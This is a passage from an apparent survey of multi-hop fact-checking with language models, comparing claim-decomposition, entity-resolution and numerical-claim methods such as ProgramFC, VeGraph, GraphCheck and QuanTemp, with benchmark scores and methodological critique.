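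With reference evidence, GPT-4o-mini scored 73.1 on three-hop claims and 68.9 on four-hop claims when it judged each claim in a single call. ReflectFact, which splits claims into steps, scored 73.8 and 70.0 without rechecking and 76.9 and 73.7 with it. On these longer claims, rechecking contributed much more than splitting. HiSS and Factcheck-GPT, two older methods that split claims without rechecking, scored below the single call at every number of hops.

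Rechecking takes extra model calls. Zhao and colleagues did not test a single-call system that could also review its own answer, and such a system might have closed some of the gap. The model can also miss its own mistake when it rechecks. In a sample of 40 ReflectFact outputs, 82.5% of the errors were facts that the model had made up or got wrong.

### Which scores can be compared

The table gives each method's HoVer scores at two, three and four hops, next to a baseline from the same paper. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100, except for the reasoning-path model, whose scores are accuracy.

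| Method and model | Evidence | Method: 2 / 3 / 4 hops | Baseline: 2 / 3 / 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC with five programs (Codex and FLAN-T5) | Reference | 75.7 / 68.5 / 66.8 | FLAN-T5 alone: 73.7 / 65.7 / 58.1 |
| ProgramFC with five programs (Codex and FLAN-T5) | Wikipedia search | 70.3 / 63.4 / 57.7 | FLAN-T5 alone: 69.0 / 60.2 / 55.4 |
| FOLK (text-davinci-003) | Google search of Wikipedia | 66.3 / 54.8 / 60.4 | Chain-of-thought: 54.0 / 46.6 / 48.0 |
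| MRR-FV (trained networks) | Repeated search | 71.7 / 65.1 / 62.7 | ProgramFC: 70.3 / 63.4 / 57.7 |
| Reasoning-path model (trained networks) | Repeated search | 79.1 / 77.9 / 78.4 | Best competing system: 77.9 / 76.8 / 76.0 |
| ReflectFact (GPT-4o-mini) | Reference | 83.3 / 76.9 / 73.7 | GPT-4o-mini alone: 76.7 / 73.1 / 68.9 |

Only comparisons within a row are reasonably safe, and even there the two systems may differ in more than one way. At four hops, ReflectFact scored 73.7 and MRR-FV scored 62.7, but this doesn't show that ReflectFact is better, because it was given the right passages and MRR-FV had to find them. The trained networks also had an advantage over ProgramFC, whose planner saw only 20 examples.

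FOLK's scores are especially uncertain. A score near 60 on 100 claims can be about ten points too high or too low by chance, which may be why FOLK seems to do better at four hops than at three. Zheng and colleagues still list these scores next to results on the full development set. In that comparison, FOLK appears to be MRR-FV's closest competitor at four hops.

*Towards Robust Fact-Checking* retested FOLK with GPT-4o-mini and reported scores of 59.5, 50.1 and 46.6, lower than in FOLK's original test with an older model. The paper also attributes its chain-of-thought scores to GPT-4o-mini, but six of the seven match, after rounding, those that Wang and Shu published for text-davinci-003. The researchers may have copied these scores instead of running the test again, in which case the newer system's lead partly reflects its newer model.

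### How errors compound

Suppose a check has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all succeed is pⁿ. With p = 0.9, this is 0.81 for two steps, 0.73 for three and 0.66 for four. For a four-step check to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

In practice, steps depend on each other. If the system names the wrong director, its next search will be about the wrong person. The exact probability of completing every step is the probability that the first succeeds, times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Testing each step separately with correct input gives rough estimates of these probabilities, but averaging them over all claims can still mislead. Suppose every step always succeeds on half of the claims, and each step has a 0.8 chance of success on the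 other half. The average success rate per step is 0.9, which implies a 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, chance of completing four steps. The actual chance is (1 + 0.8⁴) / 2, or about 0.70, because the failures are concentrated in the hard claims.

A failed step does not always lead to a wrong verdict. If FLAN-T5 mistakenly named Matthew McConaughey, the star of *Interstellar*, as its director, the program would still correctly reject the claim about Canada, because McConaughey is from Texas. Verdict scores can therefore make a chain of steps look more reliable than it is.

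How a system combines the parts also affects which mistakes it makes. FOLK and many similar systems reject a claim if any part fails. If a true claim has four parts and the system has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, it will reject the whole claim 18.5% of the time. The same rule makes false claims easier to catch, since the system has to find only one false part.

Retrying failed steps can help a great deal, but only if the system detects the failures. Suppose each step has a 0.9 chance of success and the system gets one retry per step. If it detects every failure, each step's chance rises to 0.99, and the chance of completing four steps rises from 0.66 to 0.96. If it detects only half of the failures and never rejects a correct result, the chance of completing all four is about 0.80. Zhao and colleagues built ReflectFact on the assumption that language models are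 better at checking an answer than at producing one. *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of how to split claims, warns that retries can also introduce errors, because a model repairing its own list of sub-claims can fix some and create new ones that still combine several facts.

Another approach is to run several chains and take the majority verdict. If each of five chains has a 66% chance of giving the right verdict, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. Using five programs improved ProgramFC's scores by much less, 1.5% on average, and on four-hop claims with search it lowered the score from 59.2 to 57.7. Codex generated all five programs, and they relied on the same FLAN-T5 model and search method, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

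### What gets lost between the parts

Splitting a claim can remove information that a judge needs. *Navigating the Noisy Crowd* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a coach who had worked for the Seattle Seahawks was also employed by the Cleveland Browns. Splitting it might produce "The coach was an employee of the Cleveland Browns", which no longer identifies the coach.

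One test of whether to include the whole claim when checking each part used EACon, a system that summarises the evidence and checks the parts of a claim separately. It ran on the open model Vicuna-13B with reference evidence. When the prompt for each part included the whole claim, the system scored 66.4 on three-hop claims and 63.4 on four-hop claims. Without the whole claim, it scored 62.6 and 55.7, lower than Vicuna scored without splitting the claims. On simpler claims from FEVEROUS, leaving out the whole claim instead raised the score from 82.5 to 89.4. The parts of those claims are less likely to depend on each other, so the extra text may only have distracted the model.

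A split can also leave out the relation between two facts. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* uses the claim that Toyozakura Toshiaki, a sumo wrestler who started out in 1989, fixed matches and that this ended his career in 2011. The system splits the claim into four parts, covering his occupation, the match-fixing, the end of his career and its start. None of them covers whether the match-fixing ended his career. If he had fixed matches but retired because of an injury, all four parts would be true even though the claim was false. Misleading posts often join accurate facts with a false "because" or "after". A system can add the relation as a separate part, but only if the model that splits the claim identifies it.

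Some claims have no obvious parts to check separately. Pan and colleagues tried claims such as "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop". Checking this one requires comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented, but the claim mentions neither date. Codex struggled to write correct programs for claims of this kind. HoVer has few of them, because most of its claims state the facts to check, so a good HoVer score is weak evidence that a method can plan checks for claims people make online.

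There is also no single correct way to split a claim. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that how a text is split changes how well supported it appears to be. For example, if a sentence contains one false fact, a system will score it as half supported when it is split into two parts and three quarters supported when it is split into four.

### Whether splitting helps the verdict

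The case for splitting a claim is strongest when it combines largely unrelated facts. One example in *CREDENCE* combines a $50 billion stimulus announcement with a fall in unemployment. A single search may find evidence for only one of these, and a judge that compares the overall meaning of the claim and the evidence may miss a small error. With separate verdicts, a human fact-checker can also see which part failed. In Gong and colleagues' tests, splitting alone raised Vicuna's scores by 1.0 to 2.9 points, as long as the whole claim stayed in the prompt.

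The argument for giving one strong model everything at once is that this keeps the relations between facts and leaves fewer places for errors to enter. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested splitting claims into their individual facts, usually two to four, and counted a claim as supported only if the document supported every fact. Splitting barely changed GPT-4's performance and had mixed effects on smaller models built for fact-checking. It also multiplied the cost by two to four, so the paper recommends against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

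ProgramFC's advantage also depended on the models it used. Gong and colleagues ran it with two other open models, Vicuna-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, and gave it reference evidence. In five of six comparisons on HoVer, it scored lower than the same model answering in a single call. With Mixtral on two-hop claims, it scored 60.0, compared with 67.9 for the single call.

Results with very small models seem to conflict. Planning helped the smallest FLAN-T5, but in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking*, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored only 0.33 on four-hop claims with the full multi-step system, compared with 0.51 with chain-of-thought prompting. This is probably because a weak model can benefit from a good plan even if it can't write one. Codex wrote the plans for FLAN-T5, while Llama had to plan and judge by itself.

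Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They took 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during five news events and split them into 1,169 parts. Annotators gave each part a verdict and marked the sentences in contemporary news articles that justified it. The researchers then asked Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, whether each rumour was true or false, varying the input.

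| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| The parts, with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| The parts with all the evidence, plus the annotators' verdicts on them | 0.587 |
| The parts with their own evidence, plus the annotators' verdicts on them | 0.627 |
| The parts with their own evidence, plus Qwen's verdicts on them | 0.596 |
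| The parts with all the evidence, plus Qwen's verdicts on them | 0.434 |

The highest score was only 0.627, even though people had chosen the evidence and judged the parts, a setup no working system could have. Correct verdicts on the parts were therefore often not enough to get the whole claim right. The setup in the last row is the closest to what a system could do by itself, and it scored 0.13 lower than checking the claim undivided. Splitting claims also lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688 on a large collection of fact-checks from many fields, and made no clear difference on claims about COVID-19. Neither of these two tests included separate evidence or verdicts for the parts.

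Only 28% of the parts that Qwen labelled false were actually false. A smaller network left 35% of the parts undecided, compared with 16% for Qwen, and Akhter and colleagues argue that leaving a doubtful part undecided does less damage than a confident wrong answer. But the smaller network found only 4% of the false parts, so it would be little use for catching misinformation.

These results support splitting a claim for the search more than for the verdict. A claim that refers to someone or something without naming it usually needs more than one search, and a stronger judge cannot supply a document that the search never returned. Once the search has found the documents, the judge can read the whole claim with all of them, and rechecking its answer may be a better use of extra computing than judging each part separately. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-14B and older or smaller models,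 so it is uncertain how far this holds for the best current models, which may write better plans but may also need them less.

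## Unnamed and ambiguous entities: tests that isolate one source of failure

Before a system can check a claim about someone, it has to work out who the claim refers to. Papers often call any difficulty with this "entity ambiguity", a term that covers three problems that need different solutions.

The business school in the Eddie George claim was a hidden entity, described but not named. *GraphCheck* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) gives another example, the claim that a musician in Tall Birds is the percussionist for a band formed in Issaquah, Washington. The musician is Davey Brozowski and the band is Modest Mouse. Each description has one correct answer, so a good enough search can find it.

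An ambiguous name fits more than one person or thing. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses a question about the best-selling pickup from the company that makes the Mustang. Ford makes a car with that name, and Fender makes a guitar. A system that assumes the car will look up Ford's sales and answer with a truck. If it assumes the guitar, it has to look up Fender's magnetic pickups, which turn the strings' vibration into a signal. "Pickup" is ambiguous only while both companies are still possible, so a system that chooses Ford too early misses that ambiguity too.

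A description can also fit several candidates. For example, a post that accuses "a senator from Ohio" of taking a bribe could refer to either of two people. More searching will produce more evidence about both senators, but it may never show which one the author meant.

In each case, a wrong choice sends every later search to accurate pages about the wrong subject, and the judge may receive no sign of the mistake.

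### Finding a hidden entity one question at a time

Pham and colleagues built the VeGraph system to identify unnamed entities before judging the rest of a claim. A language model first rewrites the claim as triplets, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and replaces each unnamed entity with a label such as X1 or X2.

One of their examples is a claim about a TV show starring Pāvels Gumennikovs. The claim adds that the creator of *The Borowitz Report*, a satirical news column, wrote the show and that Joseph Marcell played the butler. With X1 for the show and X2 for the writer, the triplets are:

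- X1 stars Pāvels Gumennikovs
- X1 was written by X2
- X2 is the creator of *The Borowitz Report*
- X1 stars Joseph Marcell
- Joseph Marcell plays the butler

VeGraph then groups the triplets that share an unknown. For each group, the model picks one or more triplets as clues and writes a question from them. It searches Wikipedia and tries to answer the question from the results.

| Round | Unknown | What VeGraph looked for | Result |
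|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X1 | A TV show starring both Gumennikovs and Marcell | Nothing found |
| 1 | X2 | The creator of *The Borowitz Report* | Andy Borowitz |
| 2 | X1 | A TV show written by Andy Borowitz | *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* |

After the first round, VeGraph replaced every X2 with Borowitz's name, which provided a new clue to X1. When a question fails, the model receives it again in the next round and has to write a different one. The process runs for up to five rounds.

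Finally, VeGraph checks the triplets it did not use to identify entities. Here it found that Gumennikovs was not in *The Fresh Prince* and correctly rejected the claim. It also wrongly rejected the statement that Marcell was in the show, but this did not affect the verdict. The example shows why a single question is often not enough. The first question relied on the false part of the claim, so no show matched it.

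VeGraph treats the triplets behind a successful question as verified, which can let an unchecked statement through. Another claim was that an American animator and artist directed "Little Big Girl", an episode of *The Simpsons*. VeGraph generated a question about which American animator and artist had directed a *Simpsons* episode, without giving the title, and the answer was David Silverman. The show has had many directors, so this answer is no evidence about who directed "Little Big Girl". VeGraph still marked the statement that he directed it as verified, and then checked only that it was a *Simpsons* episode. Pham and colleagues present this as a correct example because the verdict matched the label.

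### How much the extra rounds help

Pham and colleagues compared VeGraph with ProgramFC and FOLK, the two planning methods from the previous section, on 200 HoVer claims for each number of hops. All three used the same search system and Llama 3 70B, an open Meta model from 2024. The researchers also limited the number of rounds to see what each round added. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100.

| System | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
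|---|---|---|---|
| VeGraph, up to five rounds | 69.70 | 66.13 | 58.59 |
| VeGraph, up to two rounds | 69.70 | 63.82 | 57.33 |
| VeGraph, one round | 69.09 | 62.34 | 54.83 |
| VeGraph, no rounds | 63.09 | 60.85 | 43.57 |
| ProgramFC, one program | 68.00 | 62.26 | 53.96 |
| ProgramFC, five programs | 71.48 | 65.88 | 53.21 |
| FOLK | 67.74 | 58.49 | 53.47 |

On four-hop claims, VeGraph scored about five points higher than either method. A score based on 200 claims can be about seven points too high or too low by chance, so this lead is only suggestive. ProgramFC with five programs scored higher than VeGraph on two-hop claims.

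The first round had a clearer effect, raising the four-hop score by 11 points, while the other four rounds together added less than 4. Most of the benefit therefore came from looking up the missing names at all, rather than from rewriting failed questions. Without any rounds, the score was below the roughly 50 that random guessing would get. This can happen when a system gives nearly every claim the same verdict, and VeGraph probably rejected most claims because it could not verify statements about X1.

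These rounds do little to resolve ambiguous names. VeGraph uses labels only for things that the claim leaves unnamed, so it has no step for choosing between two footballers called Adam Smith. On the FEVEROUS claims where annotators had marked an ambiguous name as the main difficulty, it scored 73.9, compared with 71.9 for ProgramFC with five programs, a small lead that probably has another cause.

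VeGraph also takes more computing. It made about 10 model calls and 5.6 searches per four-hop claim, compared with 5 calls and 4 searches for ProgramFC.

### Missing names and wrong names

About 30% of VeGraph's requests to identify an entity returned nothing. Four-hop claims needed about three requests each, so most of them would have had at least one failure if failures were spread evenly. The other 70% include wrong identifications, because VeGraph accepts any name that comes back. It rewrites a question and tries again only when it gets no answer.

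This happened with a claim about an actress identified only by her first drama film, *Friday Night Lights*. According to the claim, she also had a leading role in a crime thriller by the director McG, released in 2014. The actress is Amber Heard and the thriller is *3 Days to Kill*. VeGraph searched for the actress using only the clue about her debut and chose Connie Britton, who is also in *Friday Night Lights*. It then had to look for a McG thriller starring Britton. If it had started with McG's 2014 film and looked for a cast member who had also been in *Friday Night Lights*, it would have ruled Britton out.

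To see how common such mistakes were, annotators reviewed 50 wrong verdicts at each number of hops and assigned each verdict to a stage of the process.

| Where the error arose | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the claim into triplets | 29% | 15% | 17% |
| Identifying entities | 37% | 53% | 45% |
| Checking the remaining statements | 34% | 32% | 38% |

Identifying entities was the most common source of error at every level. The percentages are approximate, since 37% of 50 would be 18.5 claims. Samples of 50 are also too small to show that three-hop claims are worse than four-hop claims in this respect. The review left out cases like "Little Big Girl", where VeGraph reached the right verdict without properly identifying anyone.

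### When a failed search becomes an accusation

If VeGraph still cannot identify an entity after five rounds, it labels the whole claim "refuted". Pham and colleagues say this outcome indicates insufficient information, but a reader who saw only the verdict would think the claim was false.

The rule has some logic, because a false detail can make a description match nothing, as with the show that supposedly starred both Gumennikovs and Marcell. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false. But a search also fails when the right page is missing from the collection, is worded differently from the claim or ranks too low in the results, and VeGraph cannot distinguish these cases.

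Rejecting a claim after a failed search will often be right on HoVer, where "not supported" also covers claims that the evidence cannot settle. On a live platform, the same rule would disproportionately reject true claims about people and events with little coverage. A system that found each hidden entity 90% of the time, independently, would reject 27% of true claims that contain three hidden entities, even if it made no other mistakes.

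A better rule would be to answer "not enough information" and name the entity the system could not find. VeGraph already records its failed questions, so it could show them to a fact-checker, who might recognise the person or know where to look.

### Which entity to look for first

Jeon and Lee's GraphCheck also turns claims into triplets with blanks for hidden entities, but it tries to fill the blanks in more than one order. In the Tall Birds example, a search for the musician can return pages about actual birds, and when GraphCheck started with the musician, it filled in the wrong name, Randall Nieman. The clue to the band, "Issaquah, Washington", is much more distinctive. When GraphCheck started with the band, it found Modest Mouse and could then use that name to identify Brozowski.

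Two hidden entities in a claim can be filled in in two orders, and three can be filled in in six. It is hard to know in advance which order will work, so GraphCheck tries up to five, chosen at random if there are more. GPT-4o writes the triplets, and the smaller FLAN-T5 model fills in the blanks and checks the results. The table shows macro-F1 on HoVer.

| Evidence | Orders tried | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
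|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | One | 73.23 | 61.03 | 52.47 |
| Wikipedia search | Up to five | 73.44 | 63.46 | 55.84 |
| Search plus reference evidence | One | 78.42 | 67.77 | 64.27 |
| Search plus reference evidence | Up to five | 78.53 | 68.91 | 66.58 |

Trying more orders made almost no difference on two-hop claims, which often have at most one hidden entity. It added more than three points on four-hop claims when the system had to search for evidence. This fits the idea that order matters, but the gain may have another cause. GraphCheck supports a claim if any of the orders supports it, so each additional order gives it another chance to accept the claim. This helps it accept true claims, but can also make it accept false ones. Jeon and Lee did not compare five orders with five attempts in the same order, which would have helped separate the two effects.

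Their reason for the rule is that a "not supported" verdict may only mean that the system identified the wrong entity. Results from their two-stage version support this. That version first gives FLAN-T5 the whole claim with the search results and uses GraphCheck only if FLAN-T5 does not judge the claim supported. It rejected 1,688 of the 4,000 HoVer claims tested, but about 500 of the rejected claims were supported. Adding the first stage still raised the four-hop score from 55.84 to 63.13, partly because FLAN-T5 could use facts learned in training when the search missed a document.

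Retrieving more documents also helped when a claim had several hidden entities. Jeon and Lee retrieved 5 documents for claims with no hidden entity, 10 for claims with one and 50 for claims with more. GraphCheck's four-hop score rose by four points, while its two-hop score hardly changed. They chose the document counts that worked best on HoVer, so the gain might be smaller on other claims.

### Names that fit more than one thing

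Shared names make search less reliable. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) measured this with scientific papers, where different methods often have the same name. The study searched 144,523 titles for 1,400 papers with a shared name and 1,400 with a unique one, matched by year, field and title length. Each search used the same kind of clue about the research. BM25 keyword search ranked the right paper first for 85.1% of the unique names but only 59.4% of the shared ones.

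Models that search the web also do worse on questions with ambiguous names. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them on multi-hop questions such as which actors from the film *Heat* have won an Academy Award, when several films share that title. GPT-5 gave the complete list of answers for 13% of questions with an ambiguous name and 21% of those without one. It did badly even without the ambiguity, so shared names account for only part of the difficulty.

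MARCH is a set of 2,209 multi-hop questions that each have two reasonable readings. Park and colleagues took them from MuSiQue, an existing collection, and kept a question only if four language models agreed on the type of ambiguity. Some questions contain a word or name with two meanings, like the Mustang example. Others have unclear grammar or a detail that narrows the search too much. GPT-4.1 wrote two clear versions of each question and answered them from Wikipedia. Human reviewers checked 60 of the results and found about 90% fully valid.

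A system has to answer both readings. The next table compares MARCH with ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that mostly need only one hop. The figures are averages across three models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1).

| Method | Expected answers given, ASQA | Expected answers given, MARCH |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 69% | 18% |
| One search | 76% | 22% |
| ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and searching | 82% | 22% |
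| CLARION, which researches each reading separately | 91% | 33% |

Two people with web access gave 73% of the expected answers on a sample of 60 MARCH questions. Park and colleagues conclude that models can handle ambiguity and multi-hop reasoning separately but fail when the two occur together. Their results only partly support this. The models could answer most of the ambiguous questions in ASQA without searching, so they probably already knew much of the material. They also struggled with ordinary multi-hop questions; ReAct gave exactly the expected answer to only 13% of those in MuSiQue.

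The tests of CLARION give stronger evidence that committing early to one reading is harmful. CLARION first writes out the possible readings of a question, then searches for evidence on each. When the researchers removed the first step, Qwen3's score on MARCH fell from 39% to 25% with the same model and search system.

Ambiguous multi-hop questions are fairly common in ordinary use. Park and colleagues classified 2,085 questions from real chatbot conversations and found that 13% were of this kind. The share among online rumours could be quite different, since people write posts for readers who may already know the context.

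### Whether models notice the ambiguity

A model can know that a name has two meanings and still use the wrong one. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as Apple, Jaguar and Boeing. All the models could describe both meanings when asked directly. The researchers then asked for a fact that fits only one meaning, such as a date of birth, and scored whether the model chose that meaning.

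The models chose correctly 80% of the time when the question gave only the name, and 90.5% of the time when it also specified the type, as in "company Apple". With only the name, they were right 85% of the time when the question called for the meaning they usually preferred, and 75% when it called for the other. Their preferences largely followed Wikipedia page views. Models tended to get Walt Disney's birth date right, and he has more views than his company. When asked for Boeing's birth date, no model gave that of the founder, who has fewer views than the company.

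Asking a model to confirm its choice is an unreliable safeguard. When Sedova and colleagues showed the models their own earlier answers, no model confirmed all of its answers. GPT-3.5 denied that Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then gave the same date as the correct one. Newer models may contradict themselves less.

Asking a model the same question several times can also fail to reveal an ambiguity. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) found that models gave consistent answers 67% to 82% of the time when more than one answer could be correct. The models still assigned substantial probability to the alternatives, so getting the same answer repeatedly does not show that it is the only correct one.

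Newer models still favour famous names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested models without search on multi-hop questions with four possible answers. It first used randomly chosen wrong answers, then only ones better known than the right answer. Accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For several smaller models it changed little or rose. The paper also reports that nearly all mistakes in the second test favoured a better-known name, but this was unavoidable because every wrong option was better known.

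In another version, none of the names was right, so the correct choice was "none of the above". The 22 open models chose it only 11% of the time on average, although a few did much better. A false claim may describe a person who does not exist, and a model that always supplies a name will then check the claim against somebody else.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often identify ambiguous questions when that was the task, but when simply asked such a question, they almost always answered without mentioning the ambiguity. Claude models were the most likely to ask what the user meant.

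*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on descriptions that fit several candidates. Each of its 210 questions describes an obscure answer using only details that it shares with a famous one. Models could search the web and ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knew the distinguishing details. GPT-5 did best of 17 models but got only 13.7% right, compared with 67.9% when it received all the details at the start. The scores are low partly because the researchers revised any question that at least two of three leading models could answer without asking the user.

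The models also failed in different ways. In about 70% of its errors, GPT-5 answered after asking few or no questions. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 40% when it had to ask at least eight questions before answering, so much of its trouble came from not trying to resolve the ambiguity. Claude Sonnet 4 did search and ask questions, but in 88% of its failures it settled on the wrong candidate.

Stronger models did better by mid-2026 but still had serious trouble. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) built 211 multi-step search tasks, mainly in Chinese, with ambiguous or incorrect details at one to three points in each. The best model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, completed 43.1% of them, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 39.8%. When the researchers removed the ambiguity, accuracy rose by 27 to 40 points for the five models they retested, and Gemini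 reached 81%.

At the ambiguous points, models that searched and then asked the simulated user got past the problem 93% of the time, compared with 57% for those that guessed immediately and 52% for those that kept searching before guessing. The models may have searched longer at the harder points, so these results don't show that searching made them worse, but they do suggest that extra searching is a poor substitute for the missing detail.

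A system checking a viral post usually cannot ask the author which entity they meant. It could instead check the claim for each plausible candidate, as CLARION does for each reading of a question, and return a single verdict only if the results agree. This takes longer. With Qwen3, CLARION took about 9 seconds per MARCH question, compared with about 4 for ReAct.

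## Claims about numbers, dates and trends

A claim that contains a number can take several steps to check, even if it is short and names everyone involved. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025), a collection of claims about trends, cites earlier studies in which more than a third of the claims worth checking involved numerical data.

A checker first has to settle what the claim counts, which population and period it covers, and what unit it uses. People often leave some of these details out, so the checker has to decide what they meant. The checker then finds the figures, does the calculation and decides how much rounding to allow.

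### One claim with four answers

Here is an invented example. Someone says that burglary has doubled in Eastport, a fictional city with these fictional figures:

| Year | Burglaries | Residents | Burglaries per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 800 | 200,000 | 400 |
| 2015 | 500 | 250,000 | 200 |
| 2025 | 980 | 350,000 | 280 |

The claim gives no starting year, and "burglary" could mean either the number of burglaries or the rate per resident. Together, these choices give four possible answers for 2025:

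| Starting year | Change in number | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Up 22.5% | Down 30% |
| 2015 | Up 96% | Up 40% |

The claim that burglary has doubled is close to true only if the checker uses the number of burglaries since 2015 and accepts a 96% rise as doubling. The burglary rate has fallen since 2010.

Even a short claim about a change in the burglary rate can be multi-hop. One police table might list the burglaries for every year, but calculating the rate also requires population figures, which usually come from another agency. If the claim doesn't give a starting year, more searching may never show which one the speaker had in mind.

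### Real claims that contain numbers

*QuanTemp* (V and Anand, 2024) introduced a collection of about 15,500 numerical claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. A system has to label each claim "true", "false" or "conflicting". The "conflicting" label is mainly for claims that are partly right. The best of the first systems tested on the collection had a macro-F1 of 58.32 out of 100.

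*Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 47% of the claims in QuanTemp are about statistics, 27% about dates and times, 15% about intervals and 11% about comparisons. One statistical claim puts unemployment in Ohio at 7.2%, but at over 10% counting people who have stopped looking for work. Checking it requires two definitions of unemployment and a figure for each from the same period. A much simpler claim, about dates, credits a 1974 comedy film with inspiring the title of an Aerosmith song, and its only number is the film's release year. QuanTemp scores therefore reflect more than the ability to calculate.

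The 2025 round of CheckThat!, the annual fact-checking competition, used QuanTemp with an enlarged English test set. Ten teams entered the English contest. The winner, LIS, used one model to write search questions and trained another, with 24 billion parameters, to give verdicts. It scored 59.54 and was the only team to beat the best system from the original QuanTemp study, though the margin was not statistically significant. About 62% of the test claims were false, so a system that always answered "false" would have scored 25.6, about the same as the last-placed team's 25.57.

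LIS also scored 96.15 in Arabic and 50.34 in Spanish. The Arabic test had no "conflicting" claims, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

Results on practice data were a poor guide to the final test. In *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and reported a macro-F1 of 0.945 on claims held back from training. Their scores for the three labels average 0.88, so one of the figures must be wrong. On the official test, the model scored 0.42. They suggest that it had learned patterns specific to the practice data. But without this training, the same model, given full documents, also scored lower on the test (0.40) than on the practice data (0.61). The practice documents may therefore have contained clues that the test documents lacked.

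### Better searches, similar verdicts

QuanTemp's evidence excludes fact-checking sites but includes web pages published after the claim, which a system could not have used when the claim first appeared. This is a form of evidence leakage, a test flaw in which the searchable evidence contains the published fact-check or other material from after the claim.

V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) collected new evidence for the same claims to build QuanTemp++, described in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*. They blocked more than 150 fact-checking sites and limited each search to pages from before the claim. They also filtered by date during testing, because a page collected for one claim could be too recent for another.

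QuanTemp gathered its evidence by giving a language model each published fact-check and asking it to write the searches a fact-checker might have made, which produced about seven searches per claim. A working system has no published fact-check to consult, so QuanTemp also tested methods that use only the claim. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, gave the verdicts after training on QuanTemp claims.

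| How the system searched | Relevant evidence found in the top 10 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | None | 50.7 |
| The whole claim as one query | 32% | 55.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions about the claim | 32% | 56.5 |
| Sub-claims, as in ProgramFC | 31% | 56.6 |
| Queries from a small model trained for the task | 31% | 57.3 |
| Queries based on the published fact-check | 54% | 58.9 |

The queries based on fact-checks found far more of the relevant evidence than searching with the whole claim, but raised the verdict score by only 3.6 points. Their search advantage is also partly circular, because V and colleagues used the same queries to decide which passages were relevant. The three practical ways of splitting a claim found no more evidence in the top ten results than searching with the whole claim. They still led to slightly better verdicts, mainly on "conflicting" claims, where different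 parts need different evidence.

RoBERTa still scored only 62.9 when it received the fact-checker's own written justification instead of search results, so it would have made many mistakes even with a perfect search. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes with the same evidence.

### Choosing among several lines of reasoning

A language model can reason about the same claim several times and reach different verdicts. Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, used this to improve results on QuanTemp. A model wrote ten separate lines of reasoning for each claim, each ending in a verdict. A second, smaller model, trained on both correct and incorrect examples, scored how likely each line of reasoning was to have led to the right verdict, and the system used the verdict with the highest score.

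| How the system chose its verdict | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One line of reasoning | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| Majority vote among ten | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Trained ranker chooses among ten | 53.2 | 49.2 |
| Ranker, with extra reasoning only for harder claims | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Perfect choice among ten | 72.9 | 66.0 |

Majority voting made little difference, as with ProgramFC's five programs. The trained ranker did better, although with GPT-4o-mini it did worse on true claims. When it chose among ten lines for every claim, the F1 for "true" fell from 40.7 to 26.3, while the F1 for "false" rose from 63.1 to 74.8. The ranker may have learned that most QuanTemp claims are false, but it probably also learned something more general, because it helped on 200 political claims from another collection.

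The "perfect choice" row shows the score the system would get if it picked a correct verdict whenever at least one of the ten was correct. This upper limit is generous because some of those verdicts could be right by luck. Ten random guesses among three labels would include the right one 98% of the time.

In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models*, Prakash (2026) stopped generating new lines of reasoning once the verdict seemed stable. This cut the estimated cost by 44% with similar accuracy.

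The 2026 CheckThat! competition made ranking part of the task. Struß and colleagues describe a set-up in which teams receive each claim with 20 lines of reasoning by GPT-4o-mini, rank the lines, and give a final verdict. The ranking score is the share of all the lines with correct verdicts that appear in the top five. If all 20 lines have correct verdicts, even a perfect ranking scores only 25%, because the top five can hold only five of them. A line counts as correct if its verdict is right, even if its arithmetic is wrong.

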